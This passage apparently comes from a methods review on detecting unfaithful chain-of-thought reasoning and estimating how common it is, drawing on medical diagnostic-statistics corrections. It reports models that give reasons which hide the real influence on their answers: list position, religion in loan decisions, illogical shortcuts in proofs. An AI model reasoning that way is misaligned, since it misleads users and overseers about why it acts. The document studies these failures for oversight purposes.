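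Low rates of unfaithfulness are partly due to refusals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" answer to 27% of the questions when it had 1,024 thinking tokens, compared with 6.5% when it had 64,000. With the larger budget, it sometimes invented a reason to answer Yes or No instead.

#### Guesswork and ambiguous questions

A model that guessed could also produce contradictory pairs. If its guesses were equally likely to be Yes or No, about 2% of pairs would reach 15 out of 20 in a given direction, and about 5.5% would if it guessed Yes 55% of the time. To check for this, the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the unfaithful pairs from the eight models with the lowest unfaithfulness rates. On average, 76.5% of a model's pairs still met the criteria, or about 70% when models are weighted by their number of pairs. Most of the contradictions are therefore stable, but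 around a quarter to a third of those pairs may have first met the criteria by chance.

Ambiguous questions matter more for the models with the lowest unfaithfulness rates. The researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs, and then one of them, without seeing the filter's verdicts, judged about 2% of the remaining pairs ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.5% rate. But 2% of 4,834 pairs is about 97, far more than the 18 counted as unfaithful for DeepSeek R1. One published example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerns the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometres according to one source and 59 according to another.

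#### What a contradiction proves about one chain

If a model reliably gives contradictory answers to a clear pair of questions, no single stable rule can have produced both. The contradiction doesn't show which chain misrepresents the model's reasoning, or whether any chain does. Rewording the question might lead the model to recall different facts, which the chain then reports faithfully.

The researchers accept that this is possible but think rationalisation is more likely. The median model cited the same facts for both questions but switched its argument in 18% of its unfaithful pairs. This figure is uncertain, because the LLM judge that identified switched arguments agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.21). The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations from before it started reasoning. The best probe explained about two thirds of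 the variation in how often the model answered Yes to different types of question, so at least some of the bias was present before the model wrote anything.

One of their examples shows how little we can learn about each chain from a pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered No in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reason was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No in 126 of 200 responses, sometimes arguing that "south of" means little between continents. The 198 correct chains may be faithful. If only the 126 wrong ones are unfaithful, labelling all 400 chains unfaithful would mislabel 69% of them.

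Labelling only the wrong answers unfaithful would be more sensible, but a detector could then score well just by recognising wrong answers. Consistent pairs aren't a reliable source of faithful chains either, because an influence unrelated to the order of the question would affect both answers equally. So although contradictory pairs are good evidence that a model has an undisclosed bias, they are a poor reference standard for a detector that judges single chains.

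### Removing a suspected influence

Researchers can learn more about a particular chain by changing its prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that does this, mostly with prompts from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for surprising behaviour in another model's responses. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

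In one case, a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The small model Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. At least 26 of the original 30 choices (87%) seem to have depended on the show's position, which the reasoning didn't include as a cause. Fame may also have mattered, and putting an obscure show at the top would help test this.

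This is strong evidence about an ordinary request, and it doesn't depend on how convincing the text looks. Karvonen and colleagues offer such cases as examples and don't estimate how common they are. The system looks for unexpected behaviour, so the cases it finds aren't a random sample of chains.

The method is also better at showing that a chain is unfaithful than that it is faithful. An investigator has to think of an influence before removing it, so a failed search may only mean that nobody tried the right edit. Borderline effects are also hard to label. For their evaluation set, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. They left out everything in between, which makes the set cleaner but easier than the cases a detector would meet in ordinary use.

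Each investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Opus, so checking 600 chains this way might cost $600 to $1,200. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper investigator model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. Tools that read the studied model's activations didn't replace the edits, because none of the three tested helped an AI predict which edits would change the behaviour.

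#### Influences that show up only in the aggregate

Some influences are too weak to establish in one case but clear across thousands. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested attributes that might matter, such as gender or formal writing, and produced two versions of each application that differed in the attribute being tested. The paper called an attribute an unverbalised bias if it significantly shifted decisions and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

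Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application named a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

Religion may not have decided that pair, because the model answered each version only once and its answers vary by chance. The reported effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 of 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Chance should flip decisions about equally in both directions, so religion may account for only about 90 of the 350. If a researcher labelled a flipped pair unfaithful whenever the model's reasoning didn't mention religion, most of those labels could be wrong. Sampling each version 30 times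 would give a much better label for a single application.

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on biases they had put into a model's instructions. The method found 34 of 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly ruled out all 40 that the model was told to state. These figures measure how well the method finds biases, not how accurately it labels individual chains.

#### Panels that see the experiments

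In medicine, a panel of experts often decides the diagnosis when no single test is good enough. A panel that only reads chains of thought will miss convincing rationalisations, but researchers could also show it the results of prompt edits, repeated samples and reversed questions. The panel could then apply a written definition, such as "an influence that changes the answer in at least half of the samples and that the chain doesn't give as a reason". Hiding the detector's verdict from the panel would prevent incorporation bias.

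Any of these references will still contain some wrong labels, so the corrections for an imperfect reference apply to them too. For the rest of this section, we assume the checkers' labels are correct.

### Checking only the flagged cases

The second half of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* examines single chains of thought. The researchers looked for correct solutions that relied on an undisclosed and clearly illogical step. The problems came from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students. A language model screened the solutions, and a person reviewed the ones it flagged. In a test on problems from 2024, the model flagged 17 cases among 91 correct solutions, and the reviewer confirmed 14.

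This shows that about 82% of the flags were right, but the screening model's sensitivity is unknown because nobody reviewed the other 74 solutions. The sensitivity would be 14/16, or 0.88, if two of them contained an illogical shortcut, and 0.50 if 14 did. The researchers sensibly describe their main rates as lower bounds. These rates range from 1.2% of correct solutions for DeepSeek R1 to 18.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking.

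The screening may have missed some shortcuts. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge its own solutions in a separate chat, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions with a confirmed shortcut and in 40 of the other 56. The researchers count those 40 as false positives, which is correct only if their screening missed nothing.

Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. It arises when a case's chance of being checked depends on the test's result. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. If a study uses only the checked patients, it will usually overestimate sensitivity, because most of the cancers that the test missed are left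 out. It will also underestimate specificity, because most of the correct negatives are left out too.

Many medical researchers have overlooked the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

### The Begg and Greenes correction

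In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a simple correction that uses the checked cases to estimate how many of the unchecked ones have the condition, separately for each test result. Let q be the share of all chains that the detector flags. Among the checked chains, let a be the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful, and b the share of unflagged chains that are unfaithful.

The method assumes that the checked chains are typical of all chains with the same verdict. Then a share q × a of all chains is both flagged and unfaithful, and a share (1 − q) × b is unflagged and unfaithful. Sensitivity is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

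sensitivity = q × a / [q × a + (1 − q) × b].

The same reasoning for faithful chains gives

specificity = (1 − q) × (1 − b) / [(1 − q) × (1 − b) + q × (1 − a)].

Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 natural chains. Researchers randomly select 200 of the flagged chains and 400 of the others to check.

| | Checked | Found unfaithful | All chains | Estimated unfaithful | Estimated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
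| Flagged | 200 | 120 (60%) | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 8 (2%) | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |
| Total | 600 | 128 | 10,000 | 490 | 9,510 |

Among the checked chains, the detector flagged 120 of 128 unfaithful ones and left 392 of 472 faithful ones unflagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 0.94 and specificity of 0.83. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* uses the term "complete case analysis" for calculating accuracy from only the checked cases. Correcting for the unchecked chains gives a sensitivity of 300/490, or 0.61, and a specificity of 9,310/9,510, or 0.98.

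The two sets of figures differ because the researchers checked 40% of the flagged chains but only about 4% of the others. Each missed chain they found therefore stands for nearly 24 in the whole collection, while each confirmed flag stands for 2.5. The positive predictive value is 60% in both sets because it depends only on the flagged chains.

#### When the checked cases aren't typical

The correction fails if something besides the detector's verdict affects which chains people check. Suppose the checkers choose 400 unflagged chains that look suspicious and find that 24 are unfaithful. If they treat the 400 as typical of all unflagged chains, they would estimate that the detector missed 570 unfaithful chains and has a sensitivity of 0.34. If they instead choose 400 short chains because those are quicker to check, they might find only four unfaithful ones and estimate a sensitivity of 0.76,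 and they could not detect either error from the counts alone.

Most of the methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found for handling unchecked cases are corrections of this kind. They differ partly in whether they assume that the choice of cases to check depends only on what the researchers recorded. Researchers testing a detector can make this assumption true by randomly choosing which chains to check. Doctors often can't do this, because they would have to perform biopsies on healthy people.

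### How a few missed cases decide the result

The corrected sensitivity of 0.61 is imprecise because it depends heavily on eight chains. The 95% interval for 8 in 400 runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%, or about 80 to 370 missed chains in the whole collection. This uncertainty alone means the sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.78. The specificity stays at about 0.98 across that range.

Checking the remaining 300 flagged chains would hardly help, because about 97% of the statistical uncertainty in the sensitivity comes from the unflagged sample. Checking 1,600 unflagged chains instead of 400 would narrow the range to about 0.53 to 0.70 if 2% were again found unfaithful.

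A small sample of unflagged chains can give a misleading estimate of sensitivity. If researchers check only 100 unflagged chains and 2% of all unflagged chains are unfaithful, they have a 13% chance of finding no missed chains, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 1.00. They have a 27% chance of finding one, which gives 0.76, and a 9% chance of finding four, which gives 0.44. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, warns about this situation, where there are few false negatives.

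### Choosing which chains to check

Researchers can make better use of the same number of checks by checking more of the unflagged chains that are likely to be unfaithful. A second detector can help identify them, preferably one that uses different evidence, such as a probe if the first is an LLM judge. Suppose the second detector flags 1,500 of the 9,500 chains that the first one left unflagged. If 10% of those 1,500 chains and 0.5% of the other 8,000 are unfaithful, the total is still 190 missed chains.

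| Checks among the 1,500 | Checks among the 8,000 | Standard error of the estimated 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 400 from both | | 66 |
| 180 | 220 | 51 |
| 300 | 100 | 62 |

The split in the middle row is close to the best possible. It is as precise as a simple random sample of nearly 700 chains. The best number of checks in each group is proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p is the share that is unfaithful. Researchers don't know p in advance, but a small pilot sample can provide a rough value.

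The last row shows that a sample can concentrate too heavily on the suspicious group. If researchers checked only the 1,500 chains in that group, they would miss the 40 unfaithful chains outside it and estimate a sensitivity of 0.67. Every chain therefore needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. The analysis then weights each checked chain by one divided by that chance, so each one represents about 8 chains in the suspicious group or about 36 in the other.

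#### Hiding the detector's verdict

Checkers who know that a detector flagged a chain may read it more suspiciously. Suppose that in the main example they call 20 more doubtful flagged chains unfaithful, and call four of the eight missed chains faithful because the detector did not flag them. They would then find 140 unfaithful chains among those flagged and 4 among those not flagged, and the corrected sensitivity would rise from 0.61 to 0.79. Researchers can prevent this by removing the detector's verdicts and scores and mixing the flagged and unflagged chains in random order.

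The checkers should also use the same method for flagged and unflagged chains. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In its example, a study of a lung scan for blood clots, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. In the main example, if the checkers ran prompt edits on the flagged chains but only skimmed the others, and skimming revealed only four of the eight missed chains, the sensitivity would again look too high, at 0.76.

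#### Keeping the uncertain cases

Checkers won't be able to decide every case. Suppose they still label 120 flagged and 8 unflagged chains unfaithful, but are uncertain about 20 others in each group. If researchers drop the uncertain chains, the corrected sensitivity is about 0.63, almost the same as before.

Keeping the uncertain chains reveals much more uncertainty in the sensitivity. If all the uncertain flagged chains are faithful and all the uncertain unflagged ones are unfaithful, the sensitivity is 300/965, or 0.31. In the opposite case it is 350/540, or 0.65. Almost all of this range comes from the 20 uncertain unflagged chains, because each represents nearly 24 unflagged chains. Those 20 are therefore worth extra effort, such as more prompt edits or a second panel.

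A detector can also return uncertain verdicts. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, gives "suspect" results their own row in the table while correcting for verification bias. Researchers could do the same for an LLM judge that is allowed to answer "unclear", instead of counting those answers in one of the other rows.

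### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have checklists for reporting this kind of study. The best known is STARD, whose 2015 version has 30 items. Several of them apply to detectors with little change.

| STARD item | What to report for a detector |
|---|---|
| 9. How participants entered the study | Whether the chains are a random sample of real use or a set that someone assembled |
| 11. Choice of reference standard | Why the panel, prompt edits or paired questions suit the definition of unfaithful |
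| 12. Thresholds | The detector's threshold, and whether researchers chose it before seeing the labels |
| 13. Blinding | Whether the checkers could see the detector's verdicts |
| 15. Indeterminate results | How many chains the checkers couldn't decide, and how the analysis treated them |
| 16. Missing data | How many chains in each group nobody checked, and how the analysis allowed for this |
| 19. Flow of participants | A diagram from all 10,000 chains to the 600 checked ones |
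| 21. Range of cases | Which kinds of unfaithfulness occurred, and what the faithful chains were like |
| 22. Time between the tests | Whether the company updated the model between the original chain and the prompt edits |
| 23–24. Counts and precision | The raw counts before weighting, and intervals for every estimate |

The raw counts matter most, because other people can use them to redo the correction with different assumptions. The item on timing is easy to overlook. If a company updates its model after the original chain was written, new samples show what influences the new version, which may differ from what influenced the version that wrote the chain.

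QUADAS-2 is a tool for judging the quality of published studies. Its questions cover patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. Some of these questions identify weaknesses in the evidence on unfaithfulness detectors. One is whether a study recruited cases and controls separately, as most planted-hint collections do. Another is whether a study made inappropriate exclusions, which is a concern for FaithCoT-Bench because its annotators discarded the chains they couldn't agree on.

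Another QUADAS-2 question is whether every patient received the reference standard. On a literal reading, a study that checks a random 600 of 10,000 chains fails this question, but its estimates can be sound if it weights the results properly. A study that checks only flagged chains also fails, and in that case the problem is serious. Counting failures would treat the two studies alike, so readers also need to know why chains went unchecked.

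STARD-BLCM, a 2017 version of STARD, covers studies that use Bayesian latent class models. Researchers who follow it should explain what the unobserved classes represent, which tests they assume to be conditionally independent, and where their priors come from. For detectors, explaining the classes would mean saying whether the study estimates omission, missing attribution or something else before combining any verdicts. Researchers who add a few hundred checked chains to a latent class model also need to report how they chose those chains and whether the model treats the checkers' labels as perfect.

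## Estimating how common unfaithful reasoning is

Many people care less about a detector's accuracy than about how often a model's ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. The 600 checked chains in the previous section were enough to estimate both, since an estimated 490 unfaithful chains out of 10,000 is a prevalence of 4.9%. More often, a team has only a detector, some error rates measured elsewhere, and a large collection of unchecked natural chains. The obvious estimate of prevalence, the share of chains that the detector flags, is a bad one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed this in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and published a way to correct it.

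### From flags to prevalence

As in the Hui–Walter method, the share of all chains that a detector flags is

w = (1 − Sp) + π × J,

where π is the prevalence and J is Youden's J. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

estimated prevalence = (w + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the detector would raise if every chain were faithful. We then divide by J because replacing a faithful chain with an unfaithful one raises the expected number of flags by J, not by one.

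The result can depend heavily on the specificity. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12% of natural chains.

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.75 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.70 | 2.9% |
| 0.88 | 0 / 0.68 | 0% |

If the specificity were 0.85, the estimate would be −4.6%. The guide to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for veterinary surveys, explains that estimates below zero or above one are inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 0.90, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 only lowers the estimate from 3.3% to 2.5%.

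The problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses, notes that when prevalence is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by a keyword filter, where the condition is far more common. A team looking for unfaithful reasoning chains could do the same, but would need a separate estimate of how many unfaithful chains the filter misses.

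### How wide the interval should be

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to LLM judges and give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both error rates. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the estimate is roughly

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of unchecked chains, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faithful and unfaithful chains in the calibration set.

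Suppose the 12% comes from 10,000 natural chains, and the team measured a sensitivity of 0.80 on 100 unfaithful chains and a specificity of 0.90 on 100 faithful ones. If the team treated those rates as exact, its 95% interval for the share of unfaithful chains would be 2.0% to 3.8%. Including the uncertainty in the rates widens the interval to between 0% and 11%. Almost all of the extra width comes from having only 100 faithful chains, so running the detector on another million natural chains would hardly narrow it. With 1,000 faithful chains, the interval would be about 0.1% to 5.6%.

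Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the numerator. The LLM judge that Zaman and Srivastava compared with human annotators had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.31, so its J was about 0.2. If that judge flagged 70% of a new collection, the estimated prevalence would be 5%, but at 80% it would be 55%.

Uncertain error rates can also make it impossible to show that unfaithfulness is rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty. At a prevalence of 5%, the detector above would flag 13.5% of chains. If the team knew the detector's error rates exactly, a flag rate below about 12.9% would be convincing evidence that the prevalence is under 5%. With only 200 calibration chains, the cutoff drops to about 8.8%. That is below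 the detector's false-alarm rate of 10%, so even a model that was never unfaithful would usually fail the test. The paper calls the loss from not knowing the error rates the "Oracle Gap".

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the detector's flag rate and subtracts the detector's average error on a labelled sample:

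PPI estimate = w − (w_L − π_L).

Here w_L is the share of the labelled sample that the detector flags, and π_L is the share that is truly unfaithful. Suppose a team labels 700 randomly chosen natural chains and finds 20 unfaithful ones (2.9%), while the detector flags 91 (13%). The detector overstates the prevalence by 10.1 percentage points on the sample, so the estimate is 12% − 10.1% = 1.9%.

A later version, PPI++, limits how much influence the detector has:

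PPI++ estimate = π_L + λ × (w − w_L).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the detector. The best value depends on how closely the detector's verdicts follow the true labels. For this detector, the best value is about 0.17, which gives an estimate of 2.7%.

Rogan–Gladen needs a calibration set with enough faithful and unfaithful chains to measure the detector's error rate on each, but their proportions don't matter. PPI needs a labelled sample on which the detector's average error is the same as on the chains PPI is applied to, which in practice means a random sample of those chains.

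Lee and colleagues show that this difference matters when prevalence changes. If half the chains in a calibration set are unfaithful, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 45% of them, 5 points below the true prevalence. PPI would add those 5 points to the 12% flag rate on natural chains, giving an estimate of 17%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be 2.9%, which is correct if the detector's error rates are the same on both sets of chains.

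With a random sample of natural chains, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. It also proves that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to 700 labelled chains and 10,000 unlabelled ones, with a true prevalence of 2.9%.

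| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Counting unfaithful chains among the 700 | ±1.23 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.16 |
| PPI | ±2.36 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.34 |

Plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen are both worse than ignoring the detector. Because unfaithful chains are so rare, most of the detector's flags are false alarms, and its verdicts add more noise than information. Even PPI++ improves precision only as much as labelling another 96 chains would. A team that can label a random sample of natural chains may therefore not need the detector to estimate prevalence, though it could still use the detector's verdicts to choose which chains to check, as in two-stage sampling.

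### How the corrections perform on LLM judges

Researchers have tested these methods on judges that grade answers, compare chatbots or look for toxic text, but not on judges of unfaithful reasoning. The tests show that estimates based on raw verdicts are unreliable. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels, using a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few levels where the two kinds of error cancelled out. With 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

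They then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they tried on this task was accurate enough to improve on a direct estimate using only the same human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

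Their condition for beating human labels is much harder to meet for rare outcomes. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 when the true rate is 50% and, by the same formula, about 0.98 when it is 2%.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods using random calibration samples. When the simulated judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers nearly every possible value will contain the right one but provides almost no information. Chen and colleagues left differences between the calibration and test sets to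 future work.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) aims to gain precision by limiting the judge's possible error rates. Its method finds the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity that best fit the labelled and unlabelled cases together, with sensitivity and specificity each restricted to a 75% interval calculated from the labelled cases. If a detector flagged 16 of 20 unfaithful chains, for example, its sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.67 and 0.87.

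This reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. Setting separate limits according to how confident the judge was raised the reduction to about 30% at best. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Setting limits on the detector's error rates biases the prevalence estimate if the limits exclude the true rates, and more data won't remove that bias. When unfaithful reasoning is rare, most of the bias comes from a wrong false-alarm rate. At a prevalence of 2%, a small mistake in that rate causes 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the sensitivity, according to the formula that Shen and colleagues derive for fixed error rates.

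### When error rates don't carry over

All the Rogan–Gladen calculations above assume that the detector's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the chains of interest. Researchers often cannot verify this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, and the study accounted for uncertainty in both rates by resampling them 10,000 times. But the calibration set contained no pairs of two human-written comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates apply to such pairs "plausible but untested".

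*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting one model's results with a judge's error rates on another model can reverse a comparison between the two. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. A judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But when Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

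PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before trusting a correction. This check can miss problems, as it did on mathematics questions, where the interval for the difference in J included zero but the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were nearly tied.

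Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, a paper released in November 2026 ahead of a conference, give the exact error that remains however much data a team collects. With "cal" for the calibration set and "nat" for natural chains, it is

[π × (Se_nat − Se_cal) + (1 − π) × (Sp_cal − Sp_nat)] / J_cal.

Suppose the true prevalence is 3%, and a team corrects the flag rate using the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.90 that it measured on its calibration set.

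| Accuracy on natural chains | Flag rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.90, as assumed | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.60 / 0.90 | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.80 / 0.85 | 17.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.80 / 0.95 | 7.3% | −3.9% |

A 20-point drop in sensitivity distorts the estimate much less than a 5-point change in specificity. In the last row, the detector produces fewer false positives than the team expected, which makes the estimate negative and therefore impossible. A negative estimate can show the team that something is wrong, but nothing in the third row would.

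#### Auditing the cases of interest

Ameur and colleagues study agents, which are language models that complete tasks through a series of actions. They cite an earlier analysis of records of these actions, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of records but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that produces longer records could therefore look worse than it is, even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading.

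Their protocol, adapted here to chains of thought, runs roughly as follows:

1. Define the collection of chains whose prevalence is wanted.
2. If there is money for human labels, label a random pilot sample, giving each chain a known chance of selection.
3. Use the calibration and pilot labels to check which kinds of chain have known error rates, and whether the detector is informative on them.
4. Give a single estimate if a random audit supports it, or if the calibration set covers every kind of chain that occurs. Otherwise, report a set of possible values.
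5. Use the pilot to decide which further chains to label, with more labels where the truth is hardest to predict.

To estimate how common unfaithful reasoning is in an audited collection, researchers can predict every case's true label from its features and the judge's verdict. For each case that a person checks, they subtract the predicted label from the true one, divide the result by the case's chance of being selected for checking, and add that to the prediction. The average over all cases is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as the human labels are right, the selection chances are known, and no case's own label was used to predict it.

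In 250 simulated comparisons of four agents, the ordinary correction never ranked all four correctly, and its average error reached 24.5 points for one agent. The audited estimates had average errors below 0.3 points for every agent. The data were partly simulated, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests with real agents and judges are still needed.

They also considered correcting each group of records separately, as in reweighting by subgroup. Dividing the records by length, type of task and use of tools produced 48 groups. With 600 calibration labels, the groups with at least five labels of each kind contained only 21% of the target cases, and with 4,800 labels still only 80%. The average error fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points as the number of labels grew, whereas auditing a random 12% of the target cases kept it at about 2 points throughout.

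Ordinary 95% intervals are unreliable if people auditing natural chains keep recalculating them and stop once the result looks convincing. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated these intervals after each of 3,000 cases, the interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A confidence sequence, which is a wider interval designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%.

#### Reporting a set of values

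If nobody can audit the natural chains, and the calibration set leaves out some kinds entirely, the data may support only a range. Let ν be the part of the overall prevalence that comes from the covered kinds, and ρ the share of all chains that belong to the other kinds. Anywhere from none to all of those other chains could be unfaithful, so the prevalence lies between

ν and ν + ρ.

In an example by Ameur and colleagues, 20% of an agent's records belong to kinds without calibration data. The other kinds contribute 0.445 to the agent's success rate, so the overall rate must be between 0.445 and 0.645. The true value was 0.525. Applying the error rates from short records to all the others gave an estimate of 0.431, which is below that range.

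Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Suppose unfaithful chains of the covered kinds make up 2% of all chains, and another 30% of chains are of other kinds. Any number of those other chains could be unfaithful, so the prevalence of unfaithful reasoning is between 2% and 32%. Good evidence that at most a tenth of them are unfaithful would lower the upper limit to 5%.

### When the detector flags nothing

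*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Since w = 0, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is Sp − 1. The estimated defect rate is therefore zero if the specificity is perfect and negative otherwise, so the formula cannot recover the missed defects whatever error rates are used.

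This system's main failure was that its final check ignored the notes written by its LLM judge. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but the final check marked a conversation as failed only for technical faults, such as a missing response, or for breaking certain fixed rules. Using the notes in the final check might have helped, but changing the correction formula wouldn't have.

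Zhang and colleagues also calculate the true rate if such a check flagged 10% of cases. It would be between 29% and 56%, assuming a sensitivity of 0.18 to 0.22 and a specificity of 0.95 to 1. They present this only as an illustration, because they didn't measure specificity, and their sensitivity is the share of recurring problems caught, not the share of faulty conversations caught.

If a detector flags nothing, that result can put an upper limit on the prevalence of unfaithful reasoning, provided the detector's sensitivity on the same kind of case is known. If a detector flags none of 1,000 random natural chains, its flag rate is probably below about 0.3%. With a sensitivity of at least 0.80, the prevalence would then be below about 0.4%. But if the detector can't detect the kind of unfaithfulness that occurs naturally, the prevalence could be anything. And if its measured specificity was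 0.90, it should have raised about 100 false alarms, so zero flags would show that its measured error rates don't apply to these chains.

### From planted hints to natural chains

Researchers can produce as many unfaithful chains as they need by planting hints in prompts. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying faithfulness when conditions change, lists planted hints and expert audits as ways to approximate the true labels. But error rates measured on prompts with planted hints may not apply to natural prompts, which have none.

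Strictly, the calibration set then covers none of the natural chains, so ν is 0, ρ is 1, and the prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. Avoiding this requires assuming that a detector has the same error rates with and without a planted cue once researchers account for features such as subject and length. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that PPI with labels from a separate audit would need the same unsupported assumption, and labels from planted hints are a more extreme case.

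Specificity is more urgent to check. The faithful chains in a hint collection are often clear cases, whereas natural chains include clumsy but faithful reasoning, which could raise the false-alarm rate by several percentage points. By the formula above, that increase could triple the estimated prevalence.

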